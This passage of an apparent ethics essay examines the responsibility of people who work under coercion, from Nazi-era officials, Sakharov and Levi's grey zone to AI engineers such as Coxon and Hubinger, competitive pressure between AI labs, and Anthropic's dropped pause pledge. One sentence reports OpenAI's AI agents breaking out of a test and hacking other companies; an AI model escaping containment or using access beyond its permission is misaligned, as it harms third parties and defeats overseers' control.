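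Someone who stays to prevent harm also needs evidence that he is preventing it. The prisoners in Block 50 had some, because they could test their own vaccine and knew that most of it was useless. Moltke could see when an order came back with his changes. Lösener had census figures and his own belief that he had persuaded Himmler. Someone whose salary depends on staying is a poor judge of such evidence, so it is worth asking a person with nothing to gain from the answer, if that is safe.

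Arendt's warning is the main reason for setting a limit in advance. The limit might be an act someone will refuse to perform whatever the alternative, or a date by which they will leave if they have achieved nothing. If they wait until the moment comes, they will compare the new demand with something worse and find it acceptable. Lösener eventually reached a limit at mass murder, but he does not seem to have chosen it beforehand, and by then he had already drafted the laws. A limit matters most for people like him, who have to do some of the harm themselves to reduce it. There is no sign that Moltke set one, but he spent his working hours opposing the army's crimes, not helping to plan them.

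Finally, there must be no other way to prevent the same harm that would be safer for the people at risk, whether or not it would be safer for the official. He may do more good by warning the intended victims, or by passing the plans to someone who can stop them from being carried out, than by softening the wording of a decree.

These conditions are for people who can leave. A prisoner like Fleck has no choice about staying, so the conditions can apply only to what he does while imprisoned, and if he fails to meet them, duress may still excuse him. George does not have that excuse. If he wants to defend taking the job, he should be able to say which research he would hold back, how he would know that he had succeeded, and what would make him resign. If all he knows is that the other applicant is keener, he is taking the job for the salary, and he should ask whether he would work on chemical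 weapons for the salary alone.

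## What does an excused person still owe, and who may blame them?

In 1958, thirteen years after the liberation of Buchenwald, Fleck was still explaining what he had done there. Even if the threat of death excuses all of it, the families of the men who died in Block 46 could reasonably want him to tell them what he knew. Being excused doesn't settle how someone should feel about what they did, or what they should do about it once they are free.

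### Regret without fault

Bernard Williams's paper "Moral Luck" (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any onlooker will be sorry that it happened, but the driver will also feel what Williams calls agent-regret, because he was the one who hit the child. Other people will try to talk him out of this feeling, and they are right to, but we would have doubts about a driver who let them do so too easily. Agent-regret also tends to bring a wish to make amends. The driver may want to do something for the child's parents even if he knows that he was not at fault and that nothing he does will be enough.

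An engineer who worked under a threat has more reason for this feeling than the driver, who had an accident, because the engineer did the calculations deliberately and knew roughly what they were for. If the driver feels that he owes his victim something, it would be odd for the engineer to feel that he owes nothing, however frightened he was.

He may well be angry too. Ceva and Bagnoli think that officials who give in to pressure from a corrupt institution typically resent the threat and also feel guilty and ashamed. Both reactions make sense, because the threat came from outside and the officials know they could have resisted it, though only at great sacrifice. Ceva and Bagnoli blame the officials but not Mary, yet they think guilt is appropriate for her too. They take it as a sign of hidden shame when corrupt officials call a bribe a gift or describe a favour to a relative as a matter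 of trust.

Feeling guilty does not prove that someone is guilty. Primo Levi spent his last months at Auschwitz working in a chemical laboratory, which helped keep him alive. *La "Zona Grigia"* (Brown 2013), a study of how Levi judged other prisoners, reports that he was ashamed of this privilege although he knew he had no reason to be. Arendt thought that feeling guilty without having done anything specific was as wrong as feeling innocent when one is guilty. She complained that in postwar Germany innocent people assured each other how guilty they felt, while very few of the criminals showed any remorse. Her complaint doesn't apply to Williams's driver, who did something specific, but it is a good reason not to treat everyone who was near a crime as a participant.

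### Can responsibility begin after the harm?

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who caused a harm and whether to blame or punish them, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should help change an unjust system. She argues that people who contribute to such a system through ordinary actions, such as buying clothes made in sweatshops, share a responsibility to change it even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They meet this responsibility mainly by acting together, and how much each should do depends on things like their power, how much they benefit and how easily they can join with others. Young includes victims such as sweatshop workers, who also have a part in changing the industry.

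This kind of responsibility depends on what a person can do now, so it can bind someone who was powerless when the harm was done, although her share is very small while she remains powerless. Korolev could do almost nothing for anyone in 1940. By 1957, when his rocket launched the first satellite, he had a good deal of influence, and someone could fairly have asked him to use it for former prisoners who were still trying to clear their names.

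Young's theory needs some adjustment here because she had in mind injustices that arise when many people follow accepted rules. She kept the backward-looking idea for crimes with identifiable culprits, and a prison laboratory has many of them. Her theory also does little to explain why an engineer should do more than a taxpayer who helped fund the same weapon and now has the same influence. One possible answer, based on agent-regret, is that the engineer is trying to make amends for something he did himself. Ceva and Bagnoli cite a similar view from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, that people who took part in a corrupt institution have a greater obligation to change it.

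Young did not want to blame people who fail to meet their forward-looking responsibilities. Martha Nussbaum objects, in her foreword to Young's book, that if someone ought to do something this year and doesn't, then next year she is at fault for not having done it. I think Nussbaum is right, and her point matters for people who acted under duress. A threat may fully excuse a chemist for making a poison in 1950 but not for keeping quiet about leaking stocks of it in 1960, when she could safely speak up.

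### Sakharov's two chairs

Andrei Sakharov is perhaps the best-known scientist to have campaigned against the consequences of his own work. He could not plead duress for most of that work, because he believed in the bomb. According to the online biography *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* on sakharov.space, he could not refuse when Beria had him moved to the secret weapons laboratory, but he had already managed to refuse some things. In the autumn of 1948 he declined to join the Communist Party and told a security general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people. The authorities left him alone because they needed him.

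On 22 November 1955, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a new design that Sakharov had helped to devise. A soldier suffocated when his dugout collapsed, and a ceiling fell and killed a girl 55 kilometres from the explosion. Sakharov later wrote that he did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths but "could not escape a feeling of complicity", which is close to agent-regret. At the banquet that evening, he proposed a toast to the hope that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a dirty joke, which Sakharov understood to mean that the scientists would have no say in the bomb's use.

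His feelings about radioactive fallout had a different basis, because the deaths it caused were not accidents. He estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people over the next 5,000 years. He published two articles on the subject in 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, personally approved the one for general readers, which suited Soviet propaganda at the time, but Soviet readers could not get it.

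In July 1961 Khrushchev announced that nuclear tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him for at least half an hour in front of the other dinner guests. Sakharov then directed the work on the largest bomb ever exploded, tested that October at about 57 megatons. He had roughly halved its power to limit the harm. By his own estimate, the test could still have killed up to 570,000 people. However, this bomb produced less fallout for its size than most, and scientists still disagree about whether very small doses of radiation are harmful.

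This is the hardest part of his record to defend. He wrote that during the 1950s he had come to see atmospheric testing as a crime against humanity, so he could not plead ignorance in 1961. He could not easily plead fear either. sakharov.space says he was forced to obey, but the only penalty it describes is the rebuke, and Igor Tamm, his former teacher, had already left the weapons laboratory without harm. According to PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in the U.S.S.R*, Tamm asked to return to Moscow soon after the successful test of 1953 and spent the rest of his career on theoretical physics. Sakharov's best defence is the lesser-evil argument that he made the bomb smaller and, by staying, could still get a hearing from the leadership.

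A year later he found out how little that could be worth. Two rival laboratories had built almost identical warheads, and the government planned to test both. Sakharov offered to give up his own laboratory's test, and when that failed he telephoned Khrushchev. The minister in charge secretly moved the second test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He wrote that he had learned "you can't sit on two chairs at once".

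His position did help in 1963. Viktor Adamsky, who worked under him, suggested proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving underground tests for later. Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in August. Sakharov believed it had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. No one can say how much of the credit is his, since President Eisenhower had proposed something similar years before and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments into negotiating. But he might not have been able to help if he had left with Tamm.

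In 1968 Sakharov published an essay abroad calling for democracy and intellectual freedom, and the authorities removed him from secret work. He did not resign. He went on to campaign for human rights, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, and spent nearly seven years in internal exile after condemning the invasion of Afghanistan.

Repair normally means doing something for the people one has harmed, and he had no way to do that for the victims of fallout. Nobody can identify them, because their cancers look like everyone else's, and if his estimate was right, most of them have not been born. The treaty protected other people from the same danger, which was probably the nearest thing to repair available to him. His human rights work was brave, but it helped a different group of people again and could not make amends to anyone who breathed the fallout.

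His later actions were a large part of what he owed, not merely a sign that he had owed something all along. On Young's view, his unusual knowledge and influence gave him a responsibility to use them against testing, and he did so even as the consequences for him grew worse. This doesn't make his decision to direct the 1961 test any better, but it is a good reason for people who know about that decision to admire him anyway.

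### What might they owe?

Nadia, the missile engineer, never believed in her work and did it only because she feared the camp, so her excuse is as good as such excuses get. Suppose the government that threatened her used the missile on a town and has since fallen. She might still owe several things, and the original threat affects them differently.

The first thing an excused engineer owes is the truth. Only a few people know who gave the orders, what the engineers knew and what happened to anyone who objected, and the survivors cannot find out without them. Her duty to testify depends on what she knows and whether it is safe to speak, and hardly at all on how free she was at the time. A good excuse may make it easier for her to speak, because she has less to hide. The temptation to tell a flattering story instead can be strong, as it was for the physicists at Farm Hall, who agreed on one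 over meals. She needn't publish the missile's design, and there may be good reasons not to. Sakharov kept his promise to protect military secrets for the rest of his life, but he still told people how nuclear tests were harming them.

Warning people who are still in danger is similar but more urgent, and it may justify taking some risk. The warning need not be about the same weapon. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed the danger of nuclear weapons.

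How much Nadia should do to help the victims, for instance with money, should depend much more on how free she was. The people who ordered the attack owe the most, followed by those who built the missile willingly. Nadia owes far less, and she may have a claim to compensation for the years she spent under threat. What she gained also matters. The Soviet government gave Sakharov a car, a country house and an enormous salary. It is fair to ask someone who has kept rewards like these to give more than a prisoner who came out with nothing, even if both acted from fear.

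Whether she must leave depends on the threat she faces now. Once she can safely resign, she has the same duty as anyone else not to help build missiles for unjust attacks. But people who have been trapped for years may find it hard to notice that they can leave, and we should allow them some time.

### Who am I to judge?

Levi used the term "grey zone" for the space in the camps between victims and persecutors. In his 1986 essay of that name, he described prisoners who cooperated with the SS to survive. Some smoothed beds or checked for lice in return for a little more soup. Others, the Kapos, commanded work squads and could beat people to death. The most extreme case was the Sonderkommandos, squads of mostly Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to run the gas chambers and crematoria.

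*Grey Zone* (Craps, 2024) explains that Levi thought we may excuse or condemn some of these people, but that nobody has the authority to judge the Sonderkommandos. He also wanted to suspend judgement on Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the Jewish council in the Lodz ghetto, whereas Arendt had harshly criticised the councils in 1963 for helping the Nazis round people up. But Levi did not think that everyone was equally guilty, and he called it "a moral disease" to confuse the murderers with their victims.

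Arendt's essay on personal responsibility, written more than twenty years before Levi's, answers critics who had told her that only people who had been there could judge. Eichmann had said the same to his judges, and claimed that the alternatives to obeying were a legend invented after the war. The refusals that Kitterman later collected show that he was wrong about the alternatives. Arendt replied to her critics that we could have neither historians nor courts if we could not judge events we did not witness. She also denied that judging is arrogant, since a judge can condemn a murderer and still think that he might have done the same himself. She suspected that people who ask "Who am I to judge?" often mean that everybody is equally bad, so that nobody has to answer for anything.

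Brown argues that Levi could not help judging, even when he warned against it. Levi called the collaborators "never likeable, never transparent" and wrote that their guilt grew with their freedom of choice. He said that, if forced to judge, he would lightheartedly acquit those who had contributed least under the greatest pressure. But that is already a judgement, and a sensible one, on much the same scale that courts use when they ask what a reasonably firm person could have withstood.

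One of Levi's own verdicts shows why he was cautious. In his first book about Auschwitz, he described a prisoner he called Henri as cold and cunning, like the serpent in Genesis. Henri survived by stealing and by making people pity him. The real Henri, Paul Steinberg, published a memoir in 1996, after Levi's death. Steinberg had been eighteen in the camp, four years younger than Levi had said. He conceded that Levi was probably right about him, but wondered whether he could have changed the verdict by explaining the circumstances. Levi got an important fact wrong even though he had been there, so having been there isn't enough to judge someone well, and it isn't necessary for judging them either.

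I think Arendt is right that outsiders may judge, and Levi is right that in the worst cases they should not expect to reach a verdict. But few scientists have been in anything like the position of the Sonderkommandos. Von Braun could have sent someone else to Buchenwald, and putting him in the grey zone because the Gestapo had once arrested him would misuse Levi's idea. Brown similarly criticizes Levi for including the Vichy government in the grey zone when much of its antisemitism was its own.

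Judging an act is also different from blaming someone to her face. The police who threatened Nadia may know that her work on the missiles was wrong, but it would be outrageous for them to reproach her. A survivor of the attack is entitled to be angry with her without first finding out what she was threatened with. Everyone else ought to find out before they say anything. Even someone who refused the same demand, as al-Shahristani did, should hesitate to blame her, because refusing is far more than we can expect of most people.

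### The people who made the threat

If fear excuses the prisoners at Suzdal for working on plague weapons, the officials who imprisoned them are still to blame, both for the weapons and for what they did to the prisoners. Levi quotes the Italian novelist Alessandro Manzoni, who wrote that oppressors are guilty of the harm they do and of how they twist the minds of the people they injure. A state that makes a decent biologist cultivate plague for a weapon has wronged her, even if nobody ever uses the weapon.

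Reducing one person's blame does not require increasing anyone else's. A police chief who threatens a willing engineer is just as much to blame for the threat as one who threatens an unwilling engineer, and the willing engineer is to blame too. Officials may have been under threat themselves. Beria's subordinates had good reason to fear him, and some could plead duress for part of what they did. But the people at the top of the chain of threats could have stopped making them without being punished, so they have no such excuse.

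Those people should pay most of the cost of putting things right for the victims of the weapons and the scientists they forced to build them, but many of them die in office or lose everything when they fall from power. Arendt distinguishes personal guilt, which nobody can inherit, from the political responsibility that every government takes on for what its predecessors did. On that view, the new government in Nadia's country owes compensation to the people of the town, and probably something to Nadia, even if none of its ministers had any part in what happened to them.

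## Are engineers at AI companies trapped by competition?

Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". To explain why people who fear the technology go on building it, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes, "but they are locked in a race to get there first".

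"Locked" is a strong word for people who can resign at any time, and nobody had threatened Coxon with anything like Nadia's camp. But an engineer who resigns loses something, and a company that stops while its rivals continue might lose a great deal.

### What it costs to resign

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after they have worked there for some time. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six, so he left with no Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, and Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity.

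Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, except that none vest until she has worked six months. If she leaves after a year, she gives up $3 million. That money was pay for three years of work she won't do, so the company doesn't owe it to her any more than it owes her salary for those years, though losing it may feel like a fine. The six-month rule is a little harsher. If she leaves after four months, she loses a twelfth of the award, about $333,000, for work she has already done. She can fairly resent that, although she accepted the rule when she joined.

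Unvested shares are an offer by either of Nozick's baselines, because the company would not normally give them to someone who had left, and morality does not require it to. They are closer to the villa and car that kept a cynical weapons director in his job than to the threat of a return to Kolyma. A court applying the Model Penal Code would not consider them. Even a moral test that counted financial ruin would not help most of these engineers, since they stand to lose the chance of becoming rich.

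Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 probably gave its staff both a stronger reason to stay and more freedom to leave. Unvested shares are harder to give up once they have a public price. But employees who can sell the shares they already own, usually after a waiting period, need the company less, and those with several million dollars in the bank can easily afford to resign.

A work visa can be a much better reason for staying. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. If she has a sick partner or children at school, that is a serious hardship imposed by other people, and she may well be trapped in the full sense.

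Even so, the visa rule does not quite put her under duress. The government did not write it to make anyone build AI, and would apply it in the same way to an unemployed dentist. If her manager reminded her of her visa whenever she raised an objection, he would be using the rule as a coercive threat. She may also be able to leave, because another employer can take over the sponsorship, and she can look for one before she resigns. The visa is a fairly good excuse for staying during the months she needs to look, but a weaker one if she never looks.

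How much leaving harms a career depends on where someone goes. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned in 2024. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two years later he was working at Anthropic. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so moving between laboratories is easy. Leaving the industry altogether, as Coxon said he would, means losing work that very few places can offer, but that loss is not a threat.

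### OpenAI's old exit terms

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), refused to sign when he left. He said the shares were about 85% of his family's net worth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and OpenAI released most former employees from their promises.

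Vested shares belong to the employee, so a warning that she may lose them is a threat by both of Nozick's baselines. The threat was meant to keep her quiet, so the terms might partly excuse a former employee who knew of a danger in 2023 and said nothing, particularly if she had no other savings. But they don't excuse someone for staying another two years to build the next model, because she could have resigned, agreed to keep quiet and kept her shares.

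The agreements may also have affected the people who stayed, because colleagues who left in protest could not tell them why, just as Rotblat could not after promising silence at Los Alamos. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", The Hill reported. According to Engadget, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who raised safety concerns, to set up an anonymous way of alerting regulators and the public, to allow open criticism and to drop non-disparagement agreements.

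Some protections for whistleblowers at AI companies are now law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give those employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

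The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it. It protects reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not posts on social media. It also doesn't protect someone who objects that the whole industry is going too fast, since going too fast breaks no law and may not amount to a specific danger. But a safety tester who finds a particular fault and says nothing now has a weaker excuse than she would have had in 2023.

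### Ten people and one key

So far, few of these engineers look trapped. The better argument is that competition traps all of them together, even though each could leave.

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone who picks up the key can open the door and leave, but the door lets only one person through and then locks for good. While nobody has touched the key, each of the ten is free to leave, because nothing would stop her if she tried. Yet at least nine of them will remain in the room whatever they do. Each person's freedom depends on the others not using theirs, and Cohen called this collective unfreedom.

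Cohen was responding to defenders of capitalism who said that nobody forces a worker to sell his labour, since he can save up and open a shop. Cohen agreed that many individual workers could do this, but a town can support only so many shops, so workers as a class have to go on working for somebody else. John Gray, in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (2009), calls this a powerful challenge but thinks that Cohen ran together at least three arguments, each of which needs its own defence. One worry is that collective unfreedom is everywhere. Any standing passenger on a crowded train could take the last empty seat, but they cannot all take it, and we would hardly call them oppressed.

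Part of an AI engineer's position resembles Cohen's room. Suppose 1,000 engineers would like to move to harmless work with a similar salary and a visa sponsor, and there are 50 such jobs. Any one of the engineers could probably get one, but only 50 of them can. Unlike Cohen's prisoners, however, the engineers have other ways out, because they can also leave for less money. And the prisoners harm no one by staying, whereas an engineer who stays keeps building what she fears. If she could have taken one of the 50 jobs but never applied, the shortage of jobs does not excuse her.

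The companies are in almost the opposite position to Cohen's prisoners, who are each free to leave but are not free to leave as a group. If Anthropic stopped developing more powerful models, OpenAI could still stop too. Stopping might even be easier for the remaining companies, because each would have one fewer rival to fear. If all of them stopped at once, none would lose ground to another. A single company cannot end the race by stopping, but the whole group could.

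The rival laboratories are therefore not collectively unfree in Cohen's sense. They have a coordination problem, which is also a serious obstacle, but people solve coordination problems with agreements and laws. Competition law comes closest to trapping the laboratories, because American courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less. But the government could exempt safety agreements from that law, or order all the laboratories to slow down. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would suspend AI development until the United States had a federal regulator for it (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

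How free the group is also depends on whom we include. Five American companies could meet and agree to stop, yet still worry that a sixth in China would continue. That makes agreement harder, but the race still differs from Cohen's room because the Chinese company could stop too.

### Would they pause if the others did?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as one in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Many statements from the companies suggest a milder problem, in which each would be glad to slow down if it could rely on the others to do the same. The table shows how much a company might value each outcome in the two cases. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the general point.

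| The company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it would prefer a joint pause to winning | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if it would prefer winning to a joint pause | 4 | 1 |

If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average. For a company that prefers a joint pause, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so the company should pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause (p > 1/2). For a company that prefers to win, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than pausing. More trust in its rival wouldn't change that company's decision, but a fine of more than 1 for racing would.

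If the companies mean it when they say they would welcome a pause, they mostly need ways to check on one another. If some of them would rather win, they need a law with penalties. Their statements cannot settle which is true, because a company that wants to win also has good reason to say it would welcome a pause.

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Among other conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. But the clause still makes one company's caution depend on its least cautious rival, which is the mechanism Coxon was worried about.

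OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies. It paused alone, and its business did not suffer badly. By November, according to Zvi's newsletter, its newest model matched Anthropic's best on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. Two weeks is a short time, and a year's pause might have ruined the company. But the claim "we cannot stop unless everyone does" is clearly too strong for a leading laboratory.

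The companies also made some progress on checking one another. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures showing how its models' ability to predict text had improved during pretraining, and asked rivals to publish theirs so that everyone could see how fast the industry was moving. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised that autumn to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. By December, Zvi thought they were letting evaluators in but giving them less access than the promise implied, largely to protect trade secrets.

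### Two colleagues with the same fear

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for faults in the company's alignment methods, answered him publicly. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic really did believe AI could kill everyone. He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from present models low.

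Hubinger stayed. He and Coxon did not disagree much about the company either. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do under pressure later. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the release of more powerful tools, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies added their support.

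Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the exchange as evidence of a trap. Everyone involved seems to think the danger is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because that would leave the most advanced work to whoever is least worried about it. On this reading, Coxon no longer found this argument a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger still did.

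Coxon mainly argued that starting on self-improving AI in these conditions should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and that a private company should not make that decision for everyone. He did not believe the race was inevitable. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, because the summer's hacking incidents had made them more likely, and he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

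Hubinger's short reply gave no full defence of staying, and we should be careful about supplying one for him. But his estimate rules out some defences. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths. If we divided those equally among 20,000 people who helped build the technology, as Glover's principle suggests, each would be responsible for 40,000 deaths. Avoiding the loss of shares or a disrupted career could not excuse that, and even a sudden move abroad seems minor by comparison. An engineer who believes Hubinger's figure and stays has to claim that her staying makes the catastrophe less likely, or at least no more likely.

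If she lowers the chance by one in a million, she saves 8,000 lives on average, which would justify almost any job, but raising it by the same amount causes 8,000 deaths on average. Whether the job is justified therefore depends almost entirely on whether her effect is good or bad, which is very hard for most individual engineers to know. People with a salary and a share award can also easily persuade themselves that their effect is good.

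The difference between the two men's jobs may matter here. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is to find out how they could go wrong, so Hubinger can more plausibly say that the danger would be greater without him. But safety researchers also help a company release its models and recruit staff who would not join a reckless one. Reck's criticism of Moltke, that his good name gave cover, could also apply to a respected safety team. Hubinger at least limited this effect by telling everyone that the company had no plan, which would have taught outsiders who trusted Anthropic because he worked there not to trust it too much.

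### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. According to The Straits Times, the company reasoned that a unilateral pause would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry, which would make everyone less safe. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

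This is a lesser-evil argument, so Anthropic has to show that its rivals would do worse, not only that they would carry on without it.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if a careful company is the first to build superintelligence and a 20% chance if a careless one is. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of coming first, the risk falls to 15%. But an extra competitor probably also makes the others hurry. If the hurry raises both risks by a third, the overall risk returns to 20% and joining has achieved nothing. If it raises them by more than a third, joining has made things worse. These figures are invented, but they show that whether joining reduces the risk depends on how much it speeds up the company's rivals, as well as how much more careful the company is than they are.

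Anthropic's answer is that it makes its rivals more careful too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In his second essay on pacing, discussed at length in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Someone who stays to prevent harm ought to have this kind of evidence, although here it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Zvi also points out that Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example from second place, so the need to set one does not explain why Anthropic has to work at the very front.

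Companies may also misjudge which of them is less cautious. If three companies each stay in the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are mistaken. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

The most worrying thing about the change is that it removed a limit set in advance, of the kind Lösener lacked. A company that drops its limit because of competition can give the same reason next year, since there will always be a competitor. Amodei might reply that the old limit was a bad one. If keeping it would have left superintelligence to reckless people, it would have led to more deaths than it prevented, and he might say it is better to admit this than to make a promise the company would have to break.

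That is a fair point about an unconditional promise, but Anthropic could have made a conditional one instead. It could name the rivals whose agreement it needs, say how it would check that they had stopped, and promise to stop within a month if they did. Making that promise would not set Anthropic back in the race, and its competitors would know exactly what to offer.

By December 2026, Amodei had partly returned to his earlier position. According to Zvi, his second essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, but he also promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Zvi complains that the essay does not explain how the company would know. The promise is also hard to reconcile with what Hubinger said in September. If the company has no plan for making superintelligence safe and is not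 clearly on track to have one, someone should say what further bad news would be a reason to stop.

Anthropic's leaders also have a weaker claim than their staff to being trapped by the race. They come closer to the Model Penal Code's exception for recklessness because they founded the company. According to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), they left OpenAI in 2021 to set up something safer. They may have been right to do so, but they knew they were adding a competitor. They therefore need to justify the race they helped to start, and cannot simply plead that it forces them to continue. A junior engineer who joined in 2026 did not create these conditions, though she could have read about them before she applied.

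### What engineers feel able to do

The engineers who get the most publicity may not be typical. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21, across five continents, about their ethical concerns at work. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Personal insecurity and employers' incentives often limited what people could do, and even relatively powerful engineers frequently could not resolve their concerns. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to notice ethical problems was not enough, because many had already noticed them but lacked the power to act.

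This was not a study of the leading AI laboratories, and it came before much of the present race. It also records what people believed would happen if they objected, and software engineers, like Kitterman's soldiers, may overestimate the danger, especially if their company has arranged for former employees to keep quiet. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a typical engineer's silence means she agrees with what her company is doing.

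*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition reduces the influence of their ethics and safety staff without anyone openly rejecting ethics. Reviewers have less time, they can advise against a release but not stop it, and so many departments share responsibility that nobody clearly has it. This is plausible, and it would explain why an engineer might feel that raising a concern through the proper channels is pointless.

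The method can't support the causal claim, however. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews, surveys or internal records. He chose companies partly because they already had public controversies over ethics, so finding some is unsurprising, and he didn't compare them with a company under less pressure. His best-known example from Google, the departure of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, came before ChatGPT started the current race. Microsoft showed much less visible conflict, but he counts that as a sign that even well-run companies are at risk. If he counts both conflict and its absence as support, the evidence doesn't test his theory. The study also leaves out Anthropic. Frimpong admits most of these limits, and the paper is best read as a list of things for someone with access to check.

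### A letter that the bosses signed

An employee who disagrees with her employer can leave or stay and object, options the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies used their voice on a scale unprecedented in the industry. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing this work.

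Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures on the statement. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed, so her signature is weaker evidence of courage than Coxon's resignation. The signers agreed only that the world may need the option to slow down, which a person can believe while working as fast as ever, and none of them promised to refuse anything.

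Yet 267 of the 1,134 signatures, or 24%, were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day the statement appeared. Some of these signers may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse, and others may have been thinking about a visa or their next employer. The proportion was higher in the 2024 letter, at six out of 13, but that letter accused the signers' own companies, so the two are hard to compare.

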